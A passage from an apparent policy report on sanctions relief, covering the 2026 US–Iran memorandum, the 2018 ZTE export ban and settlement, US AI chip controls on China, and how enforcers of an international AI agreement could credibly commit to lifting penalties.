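American officials described relief as a response to good conduct. One told reporters that the agreement gave Washington a "dial" to turn up relief if Iran behaved better, according to The Express Tribune's *What's in the MOU* (2026). Vice-President JD Vance repeatedly said that Iran got no one-sided benefits.

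Iran treated the early relief as something the United States already owed. It could point to paragraph 10, under which the Treasury would issue the oil waivers "immediately upon the signing" and continue them "until the termination of sanctions". The paragraph did not make the waivers conditional on Iran's conduct. Under paragraph 13, talks on a final deal would start only once both sides had begun carrying out five other paragraphs, including those on oil and frozen funds.

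Paragraph 13 also gave the Americans some support, because both sides had to keep carrying out the five paragraphs, which included the ceasefire and Iran's promise of safe passage. But it implied only that a breach would stop the talks, and did not say that the oil waivers would end.

The clause on frozen funds was circular, and each government could reasonably claim to be waiting for the other. The United States had to begin releasing the money before talks on a final deal could start, but the two sides were to agree on how to release it during those same talks. King & Spalding also noted that the memorandum did not define the "implementation" on which the release depended.

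The two sides also disagreed about the nuclear steps. After the first talks in Switzerland, on 21 and 22 June, Vance reported good progress on nuclear issues, but Iran's Foreign Ministry spokesman said the Americans had presented their positions with "no discussion of details". Vance expected talks about inspections that week, while Iran's deputy foreign minister said inspections would have to wait for the final agreement. Iran's new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, had allowed the signing but said he had a "different view" of what the memorandum should contain.

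### A licence that lasted fifteen days

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) published General License X on 22 June. According to OFAC's *Issuance of Iran-related General License* (2026), it allowed the production, delivery and sale of Iranian oil and petrochemicals until 21 August. Its terms were generous, as buyers could pay Iran in dollars, even where the money went to people or firms under sanctions, and could bring the oil into the United States if that was a necessary part of a sale.

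The memorandum had promised waivers that would last until sanctions ended, but this licence would expire after sixty days unless the Treasury renewed it. The law firm WilmerHale warned its clients in *New Iran Authorization Implements Memorandum of Understanding* (2026) that nothing in American law required the Treasury to keep the licence in force even that long. It reminded them that OFAC had issued a licence in 2016 allowing foreign subsidiaries of American companies to trade with Iran, and had revoked it after Trump left the nuclear deal.

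WilmerHale doubted that sixty days would be enough for a company new to Iran to find safe partners, agree on terms, ship the oil and settle any disputes. The Revolutionary Guards also remained on the American terrorism list. Victims of terrorism could sue a company for helping the Guards even if the Treasury had allowed the deal, and a future Congress could investigate the company. Early in July Iran was discussing sales with Japanese companies, but prospective buyers wanted a longer waiver and reassurance about the safety of their ships, according to a report on the Gulf Times website.

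On 7 July attackers struck three tankers in the strait, and OFAC revoked the licence the same day. OFAC's *General License X1* (2026) gave companies until 17 July to finish business already under way, but barred them from buying or loading any more oil. Any payment to a sanctioned party, such as Iran's national oil company, had to go into a blocked account in the United States. Iran could therefore deliver oil it had sold legally and have no access to the payment.

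### Who broke the terms

An American official told AFP that Iran's actions in the strait were "wholly unacceptable" and that the memorandum was "entirely performance-based", according to Gulf Times' *US revokes Iran oil waiver* (2026). The official added that the United States was still negotiating in good faith.

Iran's Foreign Ministry called the revocation a "gross violation" of paragraph 10. In the statement carried by IANS's *Iran accuses US of violating June MoU after sanctions relief reversal* (2026), it said Iran had tried in good faith to meet its obligations and accused the United States of repeated violations, directly and through Israel's actions in Lebanon.

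If Iran attacked the tankers, as Washington believed, it broke its promise to use its best efforts for safe passage. Andreas Krieg, a security expert at King's College London, told AFP that Iran was punishing ships that tried to pass through Omani waters without registering with it, and that the attacks clearly violated the ceasefire. The memorandum left the strait's future administration to talks between Iran and Oman, but that did not entitle anyone to attack ships while the talks continued.

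There had been a breakdown before the attack of 7 July. In late June the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships and bombed Iran in response, as Davenport reports, yet the oil licence survived and negotiators met again in Doha two days later. Iran therefore could not predict which incident would make it lose the licence. It also could not appeal to a neutral judge, since the mediators had announced working groups on monitoring and dispute resolution only on 22 June. In 2018, by contrast, inspectors had repeatedly confirmed Iran's compliance before Trump withdrew.

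The revocation was therefore not a clear case of a sender withdrawing relief after the target complied. A licence that the Treasury could not revoke would have let Iran keep its oil income while ships burned. But the licence was also too weak to give Iran much reason to keep the peace. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sixty days of free oil sales would have been worth 10 to Iran, but buyers' doubts cut this to 3. After fifteen days, with three-quarters of the licence left, Iran would have had only 2.25 to lose. If it valued control of the strait at 4, the threat of revocation would not have deterred it. This suggests how uncertainty about relief can also weaken the sender's influence over the target.

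The United States also quickly abandoned its promise of no new sanctions. It struck Iran again after the tanker attacks, as ANI's *Iran Condemns US Revocation of Oil Sanctions Waiver* (2026) reported. OFAC then blacklisted an Iranian financier's network and several exchange houses on 10 July, and a shipping network on 14 July, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *OFAC Targets Iranian Commercial Networks* (2026).

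On 24 August, three days after the oil licence would have expired, the Treasury tightened sanctions again. Mr. Sanctions' *August 24, 2026* (2026), a post on a specialist blog, lists a new determination about sectors of Iran's economy and the loss of several older exemptions. Among these were General Licenses F and G, which had permitted sporting and academic exchanges since 2013 and 2014 respectively. Both had survived Trump's withdrawal from the nuclear deal, and their loss was unrelated to any failure by Iran to make concessions on sport or education.

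### Why Iran wanted relief first

That summer Iran's Supreme National Security Council repeated its demands, including sanctions relief, an end to the blockade, access to frozen money and reparations for the war. It would not settle the question of the strait separately. In NOTUS's *Iran-U.S. Diplomacy Is Not Dead, but It Needs a Reset*, Ali Vaez of Crisis Group said that Tehran considered Trump unreliable and would not give up "its most potent leverage" until the United States delivered.

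Iran's ability to threaten shipping in the strait had become a new inherent guarantee. Iran could reopen the strait in return for relief and threaten ships again if the relief stopped. An enemy would also find this ability harder to destroy than centrifuges in a known building, because Iran needed only enough drones or missiles to frighten shipowners. But closing the strait hurt many countries that had no part in the dispute, and Iran could use the threat to demand fees from ships as well as to punish a broken promise. A sender facing such a threat has reason to fear that relief will fund the next round of pressure.

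Asking for relief first also makes sense for a target that expects the sender to change its mind, especially if the relief is hard to reverse. The Treasury can cancel a licence to sell oil in a day, but it cannot recover money that Iran has already spent. This helps explain why Iran kept asking for its frozen funds as well as an end to sanctions. It also meant that American officials risked more by releasing the funds than by issuing a licence.

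One solution is to exchange smaller steps. In the report's running example, the target gives up something worth 4 to escape a penalty of 10. If it concedes everything first and the sender breaks its promise, it loses 4. If the two sides divide the bargain into four equal steps, the target gives up 1 and waits for relief worth 2.5 before continuing, so it loses at most 1 if the sender breaks its promise. If the sender goes first at each step, it risks 2.5 instead of 10. Vaez recommended that Washington make a step-by-step offer of this general kind.

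The memorandum had attempted this, but its steps were hard to compare or verify. One tanker's safe passage through the strait did not prove that the next would pass safely, while the United States could point to a published licence as proof that it had done its part. Reversible steps also achieve little that lasts. When the bargain collapsed, Iran still had its enriched uranium, and nearly all US sanctions were still in place.

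Iran had other reasons for its position besides distrust. Vaez thought Iranian officials knew the United States would never pay reparations, and were asking for them to get more sanctions relief. The war had also strengthened hardliners in the Revolutionary Guards, some of whom feared that an easy deal would let Trump rebuild American forces for another attack. In the United States, Republican legislators had already suggested they might obstruct steps to reduce tension.

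The two governments still had no agreement in November. On 3 November a senior Iranian official told Reuters that the United States would have to meet Iran's conditions before the strait reopened, and that nuclear talks could start only afterwards (Hafezi, *Iran-US deal still out of reach despite heightened diplomatic efforts*, 2026). Qatari mediators were carrying a draft deal between the two sides. On 24 November Iran's chief negotiator, Mohammad Bagher Qalibaf, said there would be no talks at all until the United States had met seven conditions. Iran had not published the list, but state media said it included lifting sanctions, ending the blockade and releasing Iranian assets, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Insists No Talks with the US Until Its Conditions Are Met* (2026). Like many targets of sanctions, Washington could not be sure how much it would have to concede before the other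 side responded.

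## Technology cut-offs: ZTE and the controls on AI chips for China

In 2018 the United States imposed and then lifted a ruinous penalty on ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment that could not operate without American parts. This took less time than the American and Iranian governments spent arguing over who should move first, a dispute that was still going on more than four months after the Treasury revoked Iran's oil licence. The penalty on ZTE was an export control, a rule that stops companies from supplying certain goods or customers without government permission. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these rules, including the controls that have limited China's access to advanced AI chips since 2022. China cannot end the chip controls by meeting any demand.

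### ZTE's eighty-nine days

In 2017 ZTE pleaded guilty to violating American sanctions, having shipped American goods to Iran and North Korea. It paid $892 million. BIS banned ZTE from buying American parts for seven years, but suspended the ban as long as ZTE kept to the settlement.

ZTE had told the government that it was disciplining 35 employees involved in the shipments, but Commerce officials said this was false, according to a Reuters story in Lincoln Daily News. The law firm Akin Gump recounts that ZTE had paid bonuses to staff and senior managers involved. BIS activated the ban on 15 April 2018, and in early May ZTE announced that its main operations had stopped.

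On 13 May, President Trump announced that he and President Xi Jinping were working to get ZTE back into business, and that he had told the Commerce Department to "get it done". The law firm Thompson Hine (2018) reported that he acted against the advice of law enforcement and intelligence officials. China had made ending the ban a key demand in its trade dispute with Washington, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. lifts ban on ZTE after the Chinese firm pays $1.4-billion penalty* (2018).

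BIS and ZTE signed a new settlement on 7 June.

| What ZTE had to accept | Timing |
|---|---|
| A fine of $1 billion | Before relief |
| $400 million in escrow at an American bank, which the government could take if ZTE broke the settlement | Deposit before relief, held for up to ten years |
| A new board and senior management | ZTE made the changes before relief |
| A compliance team chosen by BIS and answerable to it | Ten years |
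| A new ban on buying American parts, suspended unless ZTE committed further violations | Ten years |

ZTE paid the fine in June and replaced its board and executives. The escrow deposit was the last step, and the law firm Wiley's *Commerce Lifts Ban on ZTE* describes it as the trigger for relief. BIS signed the escrow agreement on 11 July and lifted the ban on 13 July, after 89 days and shortly after the money arrived. ZTE's Hong Kong shares had already jumped about 24 percent on news of the agreement, so investors evidently believed that BIS would keep its promise.

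ZTE had good reason to expect relief if it complied. BIS had imposed the ban and could lift it without approval from Congress or another government. The settlement listed what ZTE had to do, and a bank could confirm the payments within hours. The ban could end before anyone decided whether ZTE had become honest. The compliance team would monitor the company's conduct over the following decade, while ZTE continued to buy parts.

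The president also wanted the ban to end. His trade adviser, Peter Navarro, described the relief as a goodwill gesture to Xi. A president who wanted to make an example of ZTE could have refused to settle, and the company would have had no conditions it could meet to end the ban. The ZTE case shows how quickly a single agency can deliver relief, but not that an agency will offer it to a target without powerful supporters.

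The escrow and the monitors mainly protected the United States. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross called them and the suspended ban "three interlocking elements" for protecting national security (Commerce Department, 2018). ZTE would lose the $400 million in escrow if it cheated, but it had no similar claim on American money if BIS restored the ban on weak grounds. Libya, by contrast, could reclaim money from its Lockerbie payments if sanctions relief did not arrive.

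ZTE could accept such one-sided terms because the alternative was closure, and a company facing ruin needs much less assurance of relief than a government that can live with its sanctions. In the report's running example, suppose the penalty is 100 instead of 10 and the target still has to give up something worth 4. The target should then comply if doing so makes the penalty more than 4 percentage points less likely.

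### The Senate's attempt to restore the ban

Senators from both parties tried to undo the settlement. Their amendment to the annual defence bill provided for the restrictions on ZTE to return if the president lifted them before the bill became law. Senator Chris Van Hollen's office announced the amendment in *Van Hollen Announces Bipartisan ZTE Amendment on Defense Bill*, and the Senate passed the bill with the amendment in June.

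The House version only barred the Defense Department from dealing with organisations that used equipment from ZTE or Huawei, another Chinese telecoms company, as MeriTalk reported. The White House and its allies in Congress promised to fight the Senate's language, and negotiators removed it in July while reconciling the two versions. The Senate then passed the final bill 87 to 10. Marco Rubio, one of the amendment's sponsors, voted against a military spending bill for the first time in his career, according to Klein's *Two US lawmakers criticise watered-down Senate bill that allows ZTE to survive*.

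Congress had kept the Jackson–Vanik amendment in force for years by doing nothing. Relief for ZTE, however, would continue unless Congress acted, so supporters of the amendment to reverse it needed both chambers to agree. Most senators cared more about passing the defence bill than about ZTE.

The senators had a serious objection, because ZTE had lied after its first settlement and a second chance might teach other companies that they could buy their way out of a ban. Some senators also feared that China could spy on Americans through ZTE's equipment, which neither a fine nor a new board would prevent. But if the amendment had become law, ZTE would have lost its suppliers again after paying $1 billion and replacing its leadership, partly because of a fear of spying that the settlement was not designed to address.

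### Chip controls with no act of compliance

AI companies train and run their models on specialised chips, and Nvidia, an American company, designs the most sought-after ones. In 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of these chips and the equipment for making them. It wanted to keep China behind in a technology with military uses. It did not publish a list of steps China could take to end the restrictions.

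A penalty of this kind is meant to deny a rival something whether or not the rival changes its conduct. That makes *p* and *q* equal in the earlier inequality, so China gains nothing by complying.

Washington has nevertheless eased and tightened the controls several times.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | The government required licences for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to meet earlier limits, which halted sales |
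| July and August 2025 | It agreed to license the H20, and Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to hand over 15 percent of the revenue from such sales |
| December 2025 | Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25 percent |
| January 2026 | BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse H200 licences and began to judge each application separately |
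| By May 2026 | The government had approved sales to ten Chinese companies |
| November 2026 | BIS restricted remote use of advanced chips, and Nvidia stopped shipping the H200 to China |

The H200 decision followed trade talks with China and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out the detailed conditions for sellers and buyers. The seller must show that American customers will not wait longer for chips, and it may ship to China at most half as many units of a product as it has shipped to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test samples, and the buyer must keep out unauthorised remote users.

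None of these conditions concerns what the Chinese government does with AI, so Beijing could not secure its companies' access by meeting them. A company that met every condition would still only have its application considered.

The rule also favoured chips exported from the United States, since BIS would still refuse shipments to China from other countries by default, as the law firm Covington (2026) noted. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the H200, so Nvidia had to bring the chips to the United States before sending them to China. This let the government collect its 25 percent as a tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The revenue gave Washington a reason to keep the sales going, but a small one compared with the military stakes.

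### Beijing holds back the buyers

When Washington allowed the H20 back into China in the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about alleged security flaws and discouraged companies from buying it. The H200 was a far better chip, but on the day BIS issued its new rule, Bloomberg Law reported that the White House adviser David Sacks had said China was "rejecting" it (Roy 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li 2026) reported that deliveries were still negligible in July.

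That month Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train AI models. They wanted companies to favour Chinese chips for inference, the everyday running of trained models. By August China was issuing import licences case by case. The United States had reportedly allowed each buyer up to 100,000 chips, but Beijing required most of them to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

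The figures below come from the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) and a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The committee counted chips from Nvidia and AMD, while Reuters counted only H200s and relied on unnamed sources.

| Stage | AI chips |
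|---|---|
| Sales to China that companies asked BIS to license | 3.4 million |
| Sales that BIS approved | More than 879,000 |
| H200s in Hong Kong awaiting entry to the mainland | About 600,000 |
| Total H200 imports that Beijing was reportedly willing to approve | Perhaps fewer than 200,000 |
| H200s that several large internet companies had each received | About 10,000 |

Chinese companies still wanted the chips. By late October sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million units of a weaker Nvidia product that complied with the controls. So the companies would have gained a lot from relief, but their government limited how much of it they could use.

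Beijing did not want to rely on a supplier that Washington could cut off again. It probably also had other motives. China was trying to build its own chip industry long before 2022, and limits on imports guarantee customers for domestic manufacturers. Beijing may also have refused the H200 to bargain for better chips. The record since 2025 doesn't show how much each motive mattered, although a ban that Washington imposed in April and reversed in July must have helped anyone in Beijing arguing for self-reliance.

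### The position in late 2026

On 15 November BIS announced a rule on remote access to American chips. The limits on physical shipments had not stopped Chinese companies from renting these chips in data centres abroad. Overseas data centres that serve companies in China and several other countries must now identify the end users. Sellers also face extra licensing requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

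Two days later Nvidia disclosed that it had stopped shipping the H200 and related chips to China, even though Washington had approved the sales. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of the chips there in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent, as AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported. Huang had resigned the week before, amid scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese businesswoman. She had led a company that investigators suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

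ZTE had needed to satisfy one agency, but by the end of 2026 a Chinese buyer of AI chips had to worry about many more officials and legislators. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written its November rule. Senators had proposed letting Congress review licences for chip sales to China. Roll Call (2026) reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had voted 42 to 2 in January for a bill to tighten licensing, despite White House opposition. By 3 December the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had agreed to testify before Congress about Nvidia and China, according to The National's *US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick agrees to testify before Congress on Nvidia* (2026).

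### How substitution weakens the promise of relief

A target that doubts its supplier can invest in a replacement. Suppose the target would lose 10 in a cut-off, a domestic industry would reduce this loss to 4, and building the industry costs 3. The industry saves the target 6 if a cut-off happens, so it is worth building if the chance of another cut-off is above one half. A reliable promise of supply, made early enough, might persuade the target not to build it.

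Once the target has built the industry, the same promise of relief is worth less to it. In the first section's example, a trusting target gained 0.8 × 10 = 8 by complying and gave up 4. With the domestic industry in place, it would gain only 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, so it refuses, although it trusts the sender as much as before. The sender cannot fix this by making its promise more believable, because even certain relief would be worth at most 4 to the target, no more than it gives up by complying.

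The money already spent also creates new opponents of relief. Domestic chipmakers lose customers when foreign chips return, so they have reason to lobby against imports.

China has not reached this point for every use. Reuters reported that the H200 had capabilities Chinese chips had yet to match, which made it useful for training. Beijing steered companies towards domestic chips for inference but allowed some H200s for training, so it was replacing American chips first where its own were good enough. Access to American chips for training therefore kept more of its value as a reward than access for inference.

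### The case for keeping the controls whatever China does

Supporters of the controls think they are worth having even if China never changes its conduct. In April 2026, after a classified briefing by intelligence agencies and other departments, the chairmen of two House committees credited the controls with strengthening the American lead in AI and wanted to end China's access to American and allied technology, according to the House Intelligence Committee (2026). One of them, Brian Mast, had argued at a hearing in January that China would probably overtake the United States if Nvidia could sell its chips there freely. Expert witnesses at the hearing doubted that China was about to take the lead, but warned that more American chips could strengthen its armed forces as well as its AI industry, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026).

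Their case holds even if China is no more dishonest than other countries. A chip can run for years after delivery, and the seller cannot take it back if the owner starts using it for weapons research. Some buyers may also be hard to separate from the military. The sales BIS approved in 2026 included chips for Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies.

Huang replied that giving up the Chinese market would harm the American technology industry. His argument is stronger if customers who cannot buy from Nvidia buy from its rivals instead, because that revenue helps the rivals catch up. Defenders of the controls can answer that China would have built its own chips anyway, and that a delay of a few years is valuable while AI is advancing quickly. The high prices in China suggest that advanced chips are scarce there, but Beijing's import limits cause part of that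 scarcity, so the prices are weak evidence that the American controls are working.

Some proposals on AI would reward China with chips for keeping an agreement, but chips are an awkward reward if supporters of the controls are right. Suppose that slowing China is worth 8 a year to the United States, and that China's compliance with an agreement is worth 6. Washington would do better to keep the controls and let the agreement fail, and Beijing could work this out before signing. A promise to supply chips is believable only if the agreement is worth more to Washington than the lead it would give up, and if China could stop complying once the chips stopped coming.

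Washington would give up less of its lead by offering weaker chips, but China can replace those most easily, and it discouraged its companies from buying the H20 for this kind of reason. Chips that China still cannot make would be a better reward, but they are the ones American legislators least want to sell. As Chinese chips improve, Washington has to offer more capable chips to give China the same incentive.

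It also matters whether China receives the chips themselves or rents computing power. No later president could take back chips already delivered, but Washington would have only future deliveries left to withhold. If China instead rented computing power in a third country, the United States could cut off access within a day of a violation. It could also do so after an election, so Beijing would have the same reason to build its own chips.

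## How enforcers of an AI agreement could commit to lifting penalties

An agreement to limit AI needs a response to a state that breaks it, and the obvious one is to cut off that state's access to chips or computing power. The state then has reason to comply again only if it expects the cut-off to end.

### What existing agreements and drafts provide

No binding international agreement on AI appears to give its members penalties to impose on one another. The Council of Europe (2026), a human rights organisation with 46 member states, calls its framework convention the first legally binding international treaty meant to keep AI use consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. By mid-June 2026 it had 21 signatories, but only the EU had ratified it (Dutch government's Treaty Database, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). It needs five ratifications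 to take effect, including at least three from Council of Europe members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. Even then, each party would be supervised by an independent oversight mechanism that it has to set up itself (CAIDP, *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence*, 2024).

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to the Shanghai government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). The Chinese government says the organization aims to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI is beneficial, safe and fair. From this description, it seems more like a forum than an enforcer that could impose and lift sanctions.

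Penalties therefore exist mainly in proposals. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests revoking the licences that let chips run, making chips deactivate themselves, or restricting trade. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes an agreement in which the likely penalty is that other states stop complying too. That penalty would be especially hard to lift because nobody can undo the training that states did in the meantime. Other work concentrates on detecting violations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), for example, leaves enforcement and withdrawal to others.

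*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a much fuller draft. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 computing operations. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared and monitored facility.

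Members could keep using their chips under supervision and would normally be allowed to buy more, while non-members would normally be refused. Scher and colleagues present this access as an incentive to join, so losing it would be a natural penalty for cheating.

If one member suspects another of a violation, the accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The dispute can then go to an Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring or restrictions, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include sabotage, seizure and military strikes.

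The table shows how various measures in the draft would end.

| Measure | What ends it |
|---|---|
| Emergency tightening of the training limits by the head of the coalition's technical body | Thirty days pass without the Council's approval |
| Halt to chip production that inspectors cannot track | The technical body declares that acceptable tracking is in place |
| Pause in a training run that shows worrying behaviour | The technical body judges it safe to continue |
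| Protective Actions | The coalition certifies that the forbidden activity has stopped, the target verifiably surrenders or destroys the hardware, or the acting state decides that the threat has passed |
| Extra restrictions, surrender of hardware or sanctions after a violation | The draft states no condition |

The draft agreement would require a state that bombs a data centre to publish its conditions for stopping and promise to stop once the target meets them, but it would place no such duty on a state that imposes sanctions over the same data centre. It also leaves open whether a violator gets its surrendered chips back and how it regains the standing of an ordinary member.

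It is also unclear who could end the sanctions. The Council takes "proactive" decisions by consensus, so if lifting a penalty counts as one, the United States or China could block it alone. The articles on voting and disputes do not stop a member from judging its own case, so either country might also be able to use the consensus rule to block a penalty against itself.

The Council can only call for sanctions, which each government would impose under its own laws. A legislature can take a long time to repeal them, as the American sanctions on the Soviet Union showed. Scher and colleagues add that the Council might refer its recommendations to the UN Security Council. If the Security Council then imposed sanctions without an end date, any permanent member could veto their removal, as was the case with Iraq.

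The website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* hosts a closely related text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. It replaces the two-member Council with a fifteen-member one, made up of the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected states. This Council would take most decisions by majority, so no single state could veto relief. But the draft lists the same penalties and also lacks conditions for ending them.

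Both texts are illustrations that leave many details to annexes, and negotiators might fill the gap in practice. The drafters also think that superintelligence could kill everyone, so they may prefer penalising too much to penalising too little. But the gap works against their aim, because a state that has been caught and expects permanent exclusion has little reason to stop and good reason to hide the rest of its programme.

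Even a state that has never cheated could lose access under these terms. It would have to switch off its chips whenever the technical body decided that existing methods could not rule out forbidden use, and the training limits could tighten suddenly. Both provisions make sense for safety, but they raise *q*, the chance that a state suffers the penalty despite complying.

### Why a return to compliance is hard to prove and to reward

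A trained AI model is a large file of numbers called weights. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Inspectors can confirm that a training run has stopped and count the chips in a building, but they cannot search every drive in a country for a copy. Iraq could not prove that it had destroyed its weapons, even though missiles are much harder to hide than files.

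Limits on chips help only partly. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so sixteen of them could hold the trillion-weight model, and the draft would leave a group of that size unmonitored. Improving the model would be slower. By the figures in the draft's notes, sixteen H100s would take about 73 days to reach the limit on further training of an existing model. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that checking whether somebody is creating a new AI is much easier than checking that an old one is not doing dangerous work.

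A penalised state might deliberately keep a copy of the model as an inherent guarantee, like the centrifuges Iran wanted to store. If the enforcers broke their promise, the state could use the model again. This would alarm the enforcers much more than a sealed hall of centrifuges, because they could not monitor the copy.

Under the earlier rule for senders, an enforcer will lift a penalty if *rD* < *k*, where *r* is the chance of damage *D* and *k* is what the enforcer loses by keeping the penalty. If *k* = 2 and *D* = 10, *r* must be below 0.2. If a hidden model could do damage of 100, *r* must be below 0.02, and inspectors may never be that sure.

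But *D* includes only the damage that the penalty would prevent, and a ban on a country's exports would not remove a hidden model. Enforcers could therefore end the measures that merely hurt the target and keep those that limit what it could do with such a model, such as inspections and chip tracking. Resolution 687 similarly provided in 1991 for monitoring in Iraq to continue after the export ban ended. Chips are harder to classify because withholding them both punishes a state and makes a hidden model less useful to it. Enforcers could compromise by allowing supervised access to chips.

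Enforcers also have to decide who was responsible. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) asks how they could tell whether a cloud company or its customer broke the rules, and whether a government was behind a company's violation. The answer affects what should count as compliance. A government that had no part in the violation can shut down the project and punish the company. If the government itself ordered the training, the enforcers will want to see much more than that.

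Enforcers can also benefit from keeping a penalty, because while a rival is shut out, their companies can win its customers and their armed forces may gain an advantage. If these benefits are worth *G* to an enforcer, it will lift the penalty only if *rD* + *G* < *k*. With *k* = 2 and *G* = 3, it does better by keeping the penalty even when it is certain that the target has complied.

The enforcers' gain from keeping a rival excluded, *G*, depends on what the agreement allows. Under a strict halt, the enforcers cannot train stronger models during the exclusion, so they gain less than they would under a looser agreement. They could still sell existing AI services to the rival's former customers.

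Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, sees a related danger in how the limits that apply to every member end. Someone who benefits from the limits may spend money to keep them after AI development has become safe. If relaxing the limits depends on a period without AI accidents, that person could cause one. Penalties on violators are a separate matter, but someone who benefits from a penalty could prolong it in the same way if it ends after a period without incidents.

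Relief may also come too late to be worth much. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If other members go on developing AI, a seven-month delay could set the penalised state back by as much as the current gap between the two leading countries. In the first section's example, a target that trusted the promise gained 8 by complying and gave up 4. If relief loses half its value each year, a one-year delay cuts the gain to 4, which only offsets what the target gave up. A strict halt to AI development would reduce this loss, but chips would still age in storage.

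### Ways to make the promise firmer

Published AI proposals already include versions of most of the mechanisms that could help enforcers commit to lifting penalties, though usually for another purpose. The idea that these mechanisms could be used to end a penalty is an inference from past sanctions.

| Device | Use in published AI proposals | Use in past sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Listed conditions and a named inspector | Ending military action | South Africa, the 2015 Iran deal, ZTE |
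| Penalties kept separate from other disputes | Limiting the aims of military action | Libya, the 2015 Iran deal |
| Release in stages | Relaxing an agreement's own limits | Libya |
| Chips or money held by a third party | Deterring withdrawal, with chips only | Lockerbie payments, ZTE |
| Compensation for wrongful delay | None in the proposals above | The refund clause in the Lockerbie settlement comes closest |
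| Hardware licences | Enforcing limits and deterring withdrawal | None |
| Expiry unless renewed | Emergency rules, and an agreement's own limits | UN sanctions, especially over civil wars |

The agreement could list what a violator must do to have the penalties lifted and name who decides whether it has done so. The state might have to stop the training run, hand over its records, move all its large groups of chips to declared sites and let inspectors interview the staff. If ninety days then passed without new evidence of a violation, the penalties would end. Inspectors could check all of these conditions, but they could never certify that no copy of the model exists.

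The drawback is that a state could do everything on the list and still have a copy. Finke describes the same trade-off in conditions for relaxing an agreement, where those that capture the real danger tend to be hard to verify.

The inspector also needs some independence. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Council can dismiss the head of the technical body, and each Council member can veto that body's decisions. A certificate of compliance gives the target little assurance if its main rival can veto it. Protecting the inspector would require the United States and China to accept someone else's judgement on a matter of national security, which both would resist. The draft even gives each of them its own verification effort.

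The United States already restricts chip sales to China for reasons unrelated to any agreement. If it added a penalty for a violation and later lifted it, the existing restrictions might still keep Chinese companies from getting more chips. The agreement would therefore have to name the measures that end on compliance, as the annexes to the Iran deal did, and forbid enforcers from reimposing them under another name. Scher and colleagues apply this principle to force, by barring states from using Protective Actions to gain territory or change a government, but not to sanctions.

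Enforcers would lose leverage over trade, human rights and military disputes, and some measures really do serve two purposes.

Enforcers could lift penalties in stages. They could first let the violator run existing models in supervised data centres abroad, then restart its own chips, then buy new ones, and finally import chipmaking machines. This order follows the reasoning of Scher and colleagues, who would control chipmaking equipment more tightly than chips because chips last only a few years, while a factory can keep producing them for much longer. Enforcers could reverse the early steps within hours, so they would risk little while they still had doubts. The later steps would give the violator a more lasting benefit.

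But relief can stall at every stage. If each of four stages has a 90 percent chance of going ahead, the target has only a 66 percent chance of getting full relief. Fixed dates, or a rule that each certificate triggers the next stage, would help, but they would also leave the enforcers less time to notice cheating.

A neutral country could hold the chips or money that a violator has to surrender, and return them when the inspector certified compliance. This would protect the violator, because the enforcers could not quietly keep the chips or give them to their own companies. Scher and colleagues mention a similar arrangement as one option for discouraging withdrawal: important AI infrastructure would be placed in third countries, where other members could seize or destroy it.

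However, stored chips lose value. If they lose a third of their value each year, they are worth about 44 percent of the original amount after two years. The enforcers could deposit enough money to cover the loss, since money keeps its value better. This escrow would also have to protect the target, unlike the one in the ZTE settlement, which protected only the United States.

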